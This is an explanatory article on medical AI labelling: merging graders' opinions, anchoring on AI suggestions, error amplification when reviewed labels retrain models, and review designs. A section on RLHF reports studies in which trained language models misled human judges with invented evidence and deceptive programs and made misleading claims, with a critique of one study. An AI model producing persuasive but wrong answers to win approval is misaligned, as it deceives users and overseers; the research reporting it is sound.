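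Anonymity doesn't prevent anchoring. Readers still see the earlier answers before they reconsider their own, and a reader who disagrees with two colleagues knows they are in the minority. Agreeing is also the quickest way to finish. But minority views often prevailed in the chest X-ray discussions, most clearly for fractures, so readers weren't simply joining the majority. The study had no panel whose members discussed cases under their own names, so it can't show how much anonymity contributed to this.

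Graders don't seem to need to meet in person to settle disagreements. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) gave the same 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel adjudicated in person, and the other four worked remotely, taking turns to review the disputed photographs. Agreement between the remote panels and the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. Two of the remote panels used a form that organised grading around specific features of the disease, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. It probably helps to discuss whether a particular bleed is present instead of whether an eye seems "moderate" overall.

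### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives every grader the same weight. If one grader is much better than the others, a project would do better to give that person's vote more weight, but it first has to know who is better. Usually it would find out by comparing each grader's labels with the correct answers, but if it had those answers, it wouldn't need the vote.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate the true answers and each grader's reliability together. Their model describes each grader by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the grader gives each answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no label, the matrix reduces to the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The method starts by treating the majority vote as a rough guide to the truth and uses it to estimate each grader's matrix. It then uses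 the matrices to work out how likely each answer is for every case, giving more weight to the more reliable graders. It estimates the matrices again from these improved answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The second step uses Bayes' rule:

probability of a true answer ∝ how common that answer is × the probability of each grader's response if it were true

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this overturns a vote. In medical terms, suppose that 20% of photographs show disease and three graders have these records:

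| Grader | Says "disease" when it is present | Says "disease" when it is absent | Answer for this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Disease |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Disease |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Healthy |

The calculation for "disease" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for "healthy" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of disease is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three graders reported disease.

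Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, show that for yes-or-no labels this amounts to a weighted vote:

weight of a grader = log[sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] + log[specificity/(1 − specificity)]

The weights in the example are 1.50, 1.47 and 3.58, so the third grader's answer counts for more than the other two combined. A grader who says "disease" 90% of the time regardless of the photograph has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%, so the two logarithms cancel and that grader's weight is zero.

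Raykar and colleagues extended the method so that it trains a classifier and estimates the labels at the same time. They tested it on 2,115 regions of mammograms whose true labels were known from biopsies, using five simulated radiologists, two of them experts and three novices. The estimated labels had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.962 for majority voting. A classifier trained by the new method had an AUC of 0.913, almost as good as one trained on the biopsy results (0.915) and better than one trained on the majority vote (0.882).

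The advantage in label quality almost disappeared with real radiologists. On 75 breast lesions that four of them had assessed, the new method's labels scored 0.944 and the majority vote's 0.937. The classifier trained by the new method still did better, at 0.879 against 0.828, but 75 lesions are too few for much confidence in either comparison. The method assumes that radiologists make their mistakes independently, as the simulated ones did. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real ones don't, since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer.

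A related approach trains a separate model for each grader and takes a weighted average of the models' predictions. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*, a review, describes work by Guan et al. in which this worked better than modelling the average grader. They used large sets of retinal photographs, and each grader had graded only a small part.

When annotators draw outlines, a project can apply similar rules to each pixel. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists the main options. A pixel can count as part of the lesion if any annotator included it, if all of them did, or if most did. The first rule tends to give a large outline, and the second tends to give a small one. STAPLE, short for Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation, instead weights the annotators by their estimated accuracy.

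*Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance* explains how STAPLE works on outlines of the heart. A reader's sensitivity is the share of pixels inside the consensus outline that the reader included, and specificity is the share of pixels outside it that the reader left out. Like Dawid and Skene's method, STAPLE alternates between estimating the consensus and estimating the readers' accuracy. It needs no outside evidence about who is right, so a reader's accuracy here means agreement with a weighted version of the group. A useful precaution is to publish separate STAPLE outlines for experts and non-experts, along with the original outlines, as *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* did.

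### Three reviewers and one suggestion

Voting and statistical weighting both rely on graders making different mistakes. If each of three graders is right with probability p and they decide independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, at least two of them are right 89.6% of the time, so the majority label is correct that often. With five such graders, the figure rises to 94.2%. Now suppose the graders review an AI's suggestions, still working independently, and a wrong suggestion lowers each one's accuracy to 30%. When the suggestion is wrong, the majority of three graders is right only 21.6% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. With five graders, the figure falls to 16.3%.

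Overall accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of photographs, and reviewers are right on 95% of those.

| Method | Accuracy where the AI is right | Accuracy where the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95.0% | 30.0% | 88.5% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 99.3% | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Majority of three graders without suggestions | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

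The vote among reviewers has the highest overall accuracy. It removes almost all of the reviewers' mistakes on correct suggestions, but it makes the AI's errors more likely to remain in the final labels. The middle column may matter more than the last if the labels will train a model or test the AI that made the suggestions. Real graders share some mistakes even without an AI, so the last row is probably too favourable.

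Discussion doesn't correct errors that every grader accepts, because a panel normally discusses only the cases on which its members disagree. Three graders who are each 80% accurate and err independently will all be wrong on 0.8% of photographs. But if three reviewers each independently accept 70% of the AI's wrong suggestions, all three will accept 34.3% of them, so about a third of the AI's errors would never be discussed.

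Dawid and Skene's method can underrate a grader who is right. Suppose three people review the AI's suggestions and a fourth labels the same photographs from scratch. Where the AI is wrong, the three reviewers often agree with one another and the fourth disagrees. The method starts from the majority vote, so it rates the fourth grader as unreliable and gives that person less weight in the next round. STAPLE has the same weakness if several people start from one AI outline and all leave out the same strip of tumour.

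Annotators can make the same errors without any AI involved. Passonneau and Carpenter report that when one of them helped to label names in news text, the annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names. An AI suggestion adds another source of shared error, and it can affect cases that the graders would have found easy on their own.

A developer can also introduce dependence by counting the AI's grade as one of the opinions that determine the label. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 regional graders in a national screening programme. Retina specialists adjudicated some images. For the rest, where the algorithm and the regional grader agreed, the researchers treated the shared grade as correct. If both made the same error, it therefore counted as correct and raised both their scores.

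*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* describes a more careful check of existing labels. The researchers sampled photographs on which the model and the human label disagreed, and two ophthalmologists graded them without seeing either answer. If the two differed, a senior colleague decided the grade. Hiding the earlier answers protects the new grades from anchoring, but only a random sample of the cases where the model and the original grader agreed could reveal errors they shared.

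### Keeping the spread of opinions

All these protocols end with one answer, even when the evidence doesn't support one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. More or better graders can reduce annotation uncertainty, which arises when graders are careless or inexperienced. They can't reduce inherent uncertainty, which arises when a photograph doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

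The test set contained photographs of skin problems. Each dermatologist who assessed a case chose possible diagnoses from 419 conditions and ranked them from most to least likely. An earlier project had combined these lists by giving a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. It then treated the condition with the most points as the right answer.

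Stutz and colleagues replaced this single answer with 1,000 plausible versions of the combined ranking for each case. The versions vary more when the dermatologists disagree, and less when the researchers assume the dermatologists are reliable. Nobody knows how reliable they are, so the researchers repeated the analysis under different assumptions. A case's annotation certainty is the share of versions that rank the most common top diagnosis first. If melanoma ranks first in 550 versions and a harmless growth of blood vessels ranks first in the other 450, certainty is 55%. A model that predicts only melanoma then scores 0.55 for that case instead of 1 or 0.

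In one case, the dermatologists' lists included both a harmless growth and melanoma. One model's three guesses included the harmless growth but not melanoma, while another model's included both. If the single official answer had been the harmless growth, the two models would have scored the same, even though the missing melanoma diagnosis would matter to a patient. With one of the researchers' two ways of generating versions of the answer, the first model scored 0.70 and the second scored 1.

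With a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, at least a quarter of cases had an annotation certainty well below 100%. A model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the labels, and developers often choose between models on smaller differences. The models' ranking also changed when the researchers compared each model's top two or three guesses with the dermatologists' top two or three diagnoses.

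Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk removed some of the doubt, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. This makes it hard for a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on high-risk cases, because the hospital first has to decide which cases are high-risk.

The researchers showed some of the most disputed cases to two dermatologists, who blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive images and only a little on mistakes. This was a small, informal exercise, but if the dermatologists were right, the graders would have reached agreement in another round of discussion without learning any more about the cases.

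Using a single label also affects estimates of a model's uncertainty. Some systems give a set of possible diagnoses, large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues set this share at 72%, using the top-ranked diagnosis as the right answer. When they checked the sets against what the dermatologists had written, coverage fell short by about 10% on average. The sets were too small because the top-ranked diagnoses made the cases look clearer than they were. Using the full spread of opinions removed the shortfall.

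The spread of graders' opinions is hard to restore once a project has discarded it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a correction that needs only the voted labels, using about 25,000 skin images and nine simulated dermatologists. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.7% to 9.3% for one model, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for another. The simulation also made every image of a given disease equally ambiguous, whereas real images of the same disease vary in ambiguity.

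Keeping the individual answers takes little effort by comparison. The public database of dog tumours stores each pathologist's label for every cell alongside the final label, so other researchers can apply a different rule. Developers also don't need a single label to calculate common scores. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for versions of measures such as the AUC that accept probabilities as labels, and notes that these versions take little extra computing.

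These methods can't detect a shared suggestion, though. Stutz and colleagues assume the dermatologists judged each case independently. If all had started from the same AI diagnosis and most had kept it, their lists would look alike, and the calculation would give high certainty for a case they might have disagreed about without the AI's suggestion.

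## What happens when reviewed labels update the model

However a project combines its graders' opinions, developers often use the resulting labels to retrain the model that made the suggestions. The model suggests a grade for a photograph, a reviewer accepts or changes it, and the project stores the result for retraining. The retrained model then suggests grades for the next batch of photographs.

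Suppose the first model mistakes specks of dust for microaneurysms, and reviewers accept some of these mistakes. The next training set then contains photographs with dust specks labelled as diseased. A model trained on them will probably make the same mistake more often and with more confidence, which gives reviewers more chances to accept it.

### How a model's errors become its training labels

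*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) defines error amplification as what happens when a model gets worse because developers update it with data that its own predictions have corrupted. In the extreme case, the model ends up predicting its own outputs instead of the intended target.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 48 hours. Suppose it wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct. With 1 for death and 0 for survival, the recorded label follows this rule:

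- 1 if the true label is 1
- 1 if the true label is 0, the model predicts 1, and z = 1
- 0 otherwise

Here z is a random draw that equals 1 with probability p, so p is the chance that a false alarm becomes the recorded label. For reviewed labels, p is the undercorrection rate for false alarms. The rule leaves out cases where reviewers accept a missed case or change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. Review has an advantage over the intensive-care example because someone can look at a photograph again, whereas nobody can find out whether a patient who died would have lived with different treatment.

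The main analysis assumes that p = 1, so every false alarm changes the record. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) had already reported in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that the false-positive rate "grows uncontrollably" with repeated updates if clinicians adopt every prediction. Setting p = 1 is unrealistic, since a hospital would not lose every patient whom software wrongly marked as dying. The simulations are useful for finding which design choices make the loop worse, but they can't predict how fast a real model would decline.

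### Two decades of simulated updates

The 2022 paper used about 31,000 samples from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of intensive-care records from Boston. The researchers trained models on the records from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients.

The threshold for raising an alarm made a large difference. The model produces a risk score between 0 and 1 and predicts death when the score exceeds a threshold that developers choose. The threshold with the best initial F1 gave a false-positive rate of 19%, while one with a slightly lower F1 gave 9%. With p = 1, the first update would corrupt 190 of every 1,000 survivors' records under the first threshold and 90 under the second. From 2002 onwards, the stricter threshold produced better models on average. For the largest network, it also ended with the higher F1, even though the alternative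 was to choose the threshold with the best F1 again after every update.

Larger models also deteriorated faster when the false-positive rate was high. The researchers compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with neural networks of one to four layers. At a false-positive rate of 10%, size made no clear difference. At 20%, the four-layer network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although it performed better when the labels were clean and plentiful. A flexible model can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, slowed the decline substantially.

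When researchers kept all the old data, updating the model in many small steps was no worse than updating it in a few large ones, because the original clean labels stayed in the training set. When they discarded old records as new ones arrived, frequent updates did more harm.

In one simulation, the researchers compared two four-layer networks that would corrupt about the same number of labels at the first update. One had a false-positive rate of 20% and p = 0.5, so half of its false alarms, chosen at random, never reached the labels. The other had a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 10% and p = 1. The first network degraded considerably less. Random correction removes some false alarms of every kind, including those the model is most confident about, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. A project that asks people to review only the cases its model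 is unsure about could easily leave the confident errors in its labels, as the second network did.

Like the workers who checked emissions figures, reviewers tend to catch simple slips and miss subtler errors, so the errors that remain form a pattern that the next model can learn. Random correction therefore does less harm to the next model than anchored review, even when both let through the same share of errors.

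### Why the measured score can hide the decline

Developers who test an updated model on recent records are using labels that earlier predictions may have changed. When p = 1, every alarm leads to a positive label, so the measured false-positive rate is zero no matter how many alarms are false. Adam and colleagues warn that a model can therefore appear to be stable or even improving while it gets worse. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, can't reveal the problem in advance, because unseen predictions can't change the labels.

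A rough calculation shows how large the gap can become. Let e be the error rate of the current model. As before, reviewers accept a share u of its wrong suggestions and spoil a share o of its right ones. Let c be the error rate that a new model would have even with perfect labels, and suppose that it also copies every error in its training labels:

e(next) = c + u·e + o·(1 − e)

The last two terms together are the error rate of the reviewed labels. In this example, c = 4%, o = 2%, and the model is initially wrong 4% of the time.

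| Undercorrection rate | Error after 1 update | After 3 updates | After 10 updates | Where it settles | Measured error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 10.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 16.2% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 6.9% |

The last column is the share of suggestions that reviewers change, which is the error a developer sees when scoring the model against reviewed labels. The least careful reviewers produce by far the worst model, yet it has the lowest measured error. A developer who watched that model from the start would see the measured error rise from 2.7% to 6.9%, but the true error rises from 4% to 27%. A small random sample of cases that people label without the model's suggestions would reveal the gap.

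The error settles at (c + o)/(1 − u + o), so each further lapse in checking adds more error than the last. Raising u from 20% to 50% adds about four percentage points to the final error, and raising it from 50% to 80% adds almost 16.

Some of the calculation's assumptions exaggerate the damage. It assumes that each update uses only the newest reviewed labels, but many projects keep their original ones. It assumes that a model copies every label error, but scattered mistakes partly cancel out, as they did with the crowd's labels for blood cells. It also keeps c fixed, although c should fall as training data accumulates. Finally, it assumes yes-or-no labels and a steady mix of cases.

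Assuming that u stays constant probably biases the result in the other direction. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers accept 20% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. The average is 50%, which would lead to a final error of 11.5% in the table. But reviewers remove most of the obvious errors from the labels and leave most of the subtle ones. If each update adds new errors of both kinds in equal numbers, the model settles at about 18% error, and four-fifths of its errors are subtle. Reviewers then accept 68% of its errors overall, even though they are as careful as they were at the start.

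### Removing bad labels afterwards

Adam and colleagues also tested ways to find or neutralise the corrupted labels without asking a person. With p = 1 and a false-positive rate of 10%, a batch with 900 recorded survivors should contain about 100 other survivors whose labels were changed to "died". An algorithm can therefore rank the recorded deaths by how likely their labels seem to be wrong and drop the top 100.

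One method retrains the model without each example in turn and checks whether it does better on trusted data. Another, Data Shapley, estimates an example's value across many possible training sets. A much simpler one drops the alarms about which the model was least confident. The researchers tested all three on records used to predict people's income and credit risk. On the income data, all three found randomly flipped labels better than chance. They were worse at finding labels that the model itself had flipped, and the simple method did best. On the credit data, none of them beat chance at finding those labels. This makes sense because such a label agrees with the model's predictions for similar cases, so it doesn't stand out.

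The crudest remedy, discarding every case in which the model had raised an alarm, worked best on the intensive-care data. This also discards correct alarms, so the model learns about deaths only from those it failed to predict. The second-best technique gives more weight to training examples that agree with a clean validation set. When there was no error amplification to prevent, however, it did worse than ordinary training because it slowed learning from new data.

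The researchers recommend a cheaper correction, adapted from work on mistaken survey answers by the economist Jerry Hausman and colleagues. During training, it replaces the model's probability f with

α + (1 − α) × f

where α is the false-positive rate. If α is 20% and the model gives a patient a 50% chance of dying, the training procedure treats this as 60%. A recorded death then looks like a smaller mistake, and training pushes the model less strongly towards certainty. The correction did well on the intensive-care data and less well on the income data. It also needs a trustworthy value for α, which becomes hard to obtain once the model has changed the labels used to measure it.

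### Mixing in labels made from scratch

Fresh human labels can keep the loop within bounds. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a system that adds two kinds of examples to its training data in each round. People label m of them without help, and the current model labels the other k. Bias here means a distortion in the overall pattern of answers, such as too many photographs tagged as women. If δ is the most by which a newly trained model's answers can depart from the pattern in its training data, then the bias never exceeds

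(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is twice δ if people label half of the new examples, and five times δ if they label a fifth. It holds for any number of rounds, provided δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows and the inputs keep coming from the same source. If every new label comes from the model, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends on how a model labels ambiguous cases. Suppose a dataset contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and some photographs don't show which of the two a person is. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label everyone in those photographs a nurse, and the next dataset will contain too many nurses. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time will be wrong more often, but it will preserve the original balance.

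Some image classifiers behave like the second model without any special design. Taori and Hashimoto trained one on 50,000 small pictures, half of them dogs, and added 5,000 pictures in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy improved by 1.6%. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy improved by 2.4%. So a model can become more accurate overall while a bias grows.

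The result was much worse for a model that described what people in photographs were doing. In the activities the researchers examined, such as cooking, about 70% of the labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. This gap makes δ about 20 points, so even the lower limit of twice δ allows the share of "female" predictions to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, that share was 95% when the model labelled half of the new examples and 97% when it labelled four-fifths. In activities with mostly male labels, the model's predictions shifted towards "male".

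The formula also failed once. The researchers had a small language model complete sentences by searching for the most likely text, and counted the quotation marks it produced. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. When the model instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula probably failed because δ isn't guaranteed to be small and shrinking for a language model that always searches for the most likely text.

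Nobody reviewed the model's labels in these experiments, so a project with attentive reviewers should do better than the formula suggests. But a reviewed label can't simply count towards m, because if reviewers accept most of the model's errors, their labels are much more like the k labels that came from the model.

### A retinopathy model retrained on corrected boxes

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a loop of review and retraining at the National Medical Center in Seoul. A model draws boxes around microaneurysms, bleeds and fatty deposits in photographs of the eye. Ophthalmologists edit the boxes, and the researchers retrain the model on the results. They started with 81 labelled images and added 50 in each of eight rounds, reaching 481. The model's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

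The final model still found only 43% of lesions, and only 55% of its boxes were correct. Reviewers of such a model have to add more than half of the lesions themselves and reject almost half of the boxes. If they keep all 55 correct boxes in every hundred but also accept a fifth of the 45 wrong ones, nine of the 64 accepted boxes, or 14%, will mark false lesions.

Ophthalmologists confirmed significantly more lesions when they started from the model's boxes than when they worked unaided, and microaneurysms made up at least 84% of the net increase. The researchers treat this as a gain in sensitivity, and it may well be one, since microaneurysms are the lesions that doctors most easily miss. But they are also the lesions that look most like specks of dust, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the extra boxes were false. They acknowledge the risk of automation bias and leave the false-confirmation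 rate to future work. For now, the software makes it quick to delete a box, and two clinicians must review any case that someone flags, but a false box that nobody doubts won't trigger that review.

The rising detection score doesn't rule out error amplification. The study compared four ways of choosing which images to label next, and all four ended with the same 481 labelled images and the same final model. The labels evidently didn't depend on which version of the model had suggested them, so the comparison couldn't have detected error amplification. The hospital's working system continues to update the model with labels from routine reading, so the problem could still occur there.

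### When a correct prediction changes the outcome

Accurate predictions can also distort a model's future training data when doctors act on them. Suppose one kind of patient has a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and only 10% fall ill. A second model trained on those records predicts 10%. Doctors then stop treating these patients, 40% fall ill, and a third model trained on the new records predicts 40% again.

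*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that repeated updates can produce this kind of swing between two values. The scores can also settle at a point where they predict the risk that remains after doctors have reacted to them. Performance can get worse even if developers become better at fitting models to data.

Adam and colleagues exclude this problem from their definition of error amplification. In the sepsis example, every label is true because the treated patients did stay well, so more careful reviewers would not change the labels. Developers would need to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it.

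It is hard to tell from a hospital's figures whether care has improved or a model has become less accurate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of monitoring, the number who returned seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted, and either change could explain this. If care has improved because of a model's warnings, retraining on the new records could remove the signals that made the model useful. When the paper appeared, hospitals had no established best practice for handling this.

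### Training a language model on people's approval

Chatbot developers also train on human judgements, usually ratings or comparisons of answers, and sometimes edits treated as preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A wrong answer can score well if it looks right to someone in a hurry.

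Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones before and after the model was trained. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training barely improved the model's correctness, but people approved more of its output and accepted far more of the wrong answers.

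| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are undercorrection rates, so in this experiment training changed u itself. In the earlier recurrence, increasing u from 41% to 65% would raise the final error from about 10% to about 16%. The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

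After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers had more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own small tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

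Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on the training set-up. They found that the code cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the text at all. Training could therefore reward answers for being persuasive, but hardly for being correct. When they repeated one experiment with the full texts, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

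The critics' own check suggests that the missing text doesn't fully explain the result in the setting they studied, although they write that it does. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original set-up. So the choice of model or one of the other changes must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

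In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention the missing text. The experiment is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to please a judge who can't check them, but weak evidence that normal RLHF produces such a model. For anyone who collects reviewed labels, whether the judge can check the answers matters more than the average effect, because a reviewer with 12 seconds per case can't check much either.

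*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace test set, the model also made more unverified claims and more technically true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preference labels used to build a reward model. Choosing answers by the reward model's score was then no better than choosing at random, which is unsurprising if half of the labels are wrong. But the score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the score would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

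### What US regulators ask about retraining

A company that sells a medical AI system in the United States may need to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes the system. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get certain changes cleared in advance. The legal basis for these plans is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to FDA slides. The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact, according to the summary of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

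These are recommendations, and the 2024 version of the guidance is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". The FDA's summary doesn't single out labels that clinicians make by correcting the device's output, but a company that plans to retrain on such labels would need to cover them in its account of how it develops and validates changes. For error amplification, the most important detail is whether the people who labelled the validation cases had seen the device's suggestions. If they had, an update that repeats the previous version's errors could pass validation because the reviewers had accepted those errors.

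The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices built on generative AI, such as those that draft reports. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that covers monitoring these devices after they go on sale. The paper sets no requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself.

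## Review procedures that reduce anchoring

Developers who retrain on reviewed labels can change the review procedure so that reviewers accept fewer wrong AI suggestions. They can also measure how many wrong suggestions reviewers still accept, which is easier. The best-known change to the procedure, asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's, has produced mixed results.

### Judging first

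In one review procedure, reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's suggestion, and may then revise their answer. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo used this procedure to label short texts in 11 languages. Annotators decided whether a text implied that the speaker was, for example, a parent or a vegetarian, and only then saw a language model's answer. The aim was to prevent anchoring, but the researchers didn't measure whether it worked.

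In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues measured the effect of having reviewers make their own judgments before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. The software flagged every finding it gave a confidence score of at least 60%. The eleven radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, while the eight who judged first marked 65%.

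The results around the 60% threshold are better evidence of anchoring, because findings that score just below and just above it should look similar apart from the flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who judged first marked 25% and 40%.

Judging first didn't make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On findings where radiologists usually agree, they did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%), though these gaps could be due to chance. They also made little use of the AI, changing their answers on only 70 of 10,560 findings.

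A newer experiment, however, found no sign that judging before seeing the AI's answer helps. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. On the last ten, participants who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right, compared with 52% for those who judged first. This gap could be due to chance, and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture on those recordings. Only six participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

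The accuracy of participants' first answers in this experiment didn't fall as the AI failed, and on the last 30 recordings their first answers were more accurate than their final ones. Some participants must have changed a right answer to a wrong one. A project that asks people to judge first should therefore store both answers, because the first may be the better label.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion takes about as long as labelling from scratch, plus the time for a second look. This may add little time when the label is a single grade. For a tumour outline, the reviewer would have to draw the whole shape first, which loses nearly all the time that review was supposed to save.

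### Hiding the suggestion on a random sample

It takes less work to hide the suggestion on only some cases, chosen at random. Comparing these with the rest shows how much the suggestions change reviewers' answers.

Suppose graders label 800 photographs. The AI grades all of them, but a computer picks 400 at random on which the graders don't see its answer. Their labels match the hidden suggestion on 82% of those photographs and the visible suggestion on 93% of the other 400. Visibility therefore adds 11 points of agreement, with this standard error:

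standard error = √(0.82 × 0.18/400 + 0.93 × 0.07/400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points (11 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation treats the 800 decisions as independent. Each grader should label photographs of both kinds, so that differences between graders aren't mistaken for an effect of the suggestions.

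The 11 points don't show whether the labels got better. Suppose that the labels are yes or no, and that the AI is right on 360 photographs in each group of 400. The same rise in agreement could come about in two very different ways:

| | Suggestion hidden | Visible and mostly helpful | Visible and mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the AI where it is right (of 360) | 316 | 356 | 336 |
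| Labels that match the AI where it is wrong (of 40) | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| All matches | 328 (82%) | 372 (93%) | 372 (93%) |
| Correct labels | 344 (86%) | 380 (95%) | 340 (85%) |

Distinguishing the last two columns requires a reference standard set by people who have not seen the AI's suggestions. They also have to check photographs on which the grader and the AI agreed, because the accepted errors are among them. The graders would have made some of these errors anyway. The first column shows that they matched 12 of the AI's 40 wrong answers without seeing them, so in the helpful case the suggestions account for only about four of the 16 accepted errors.

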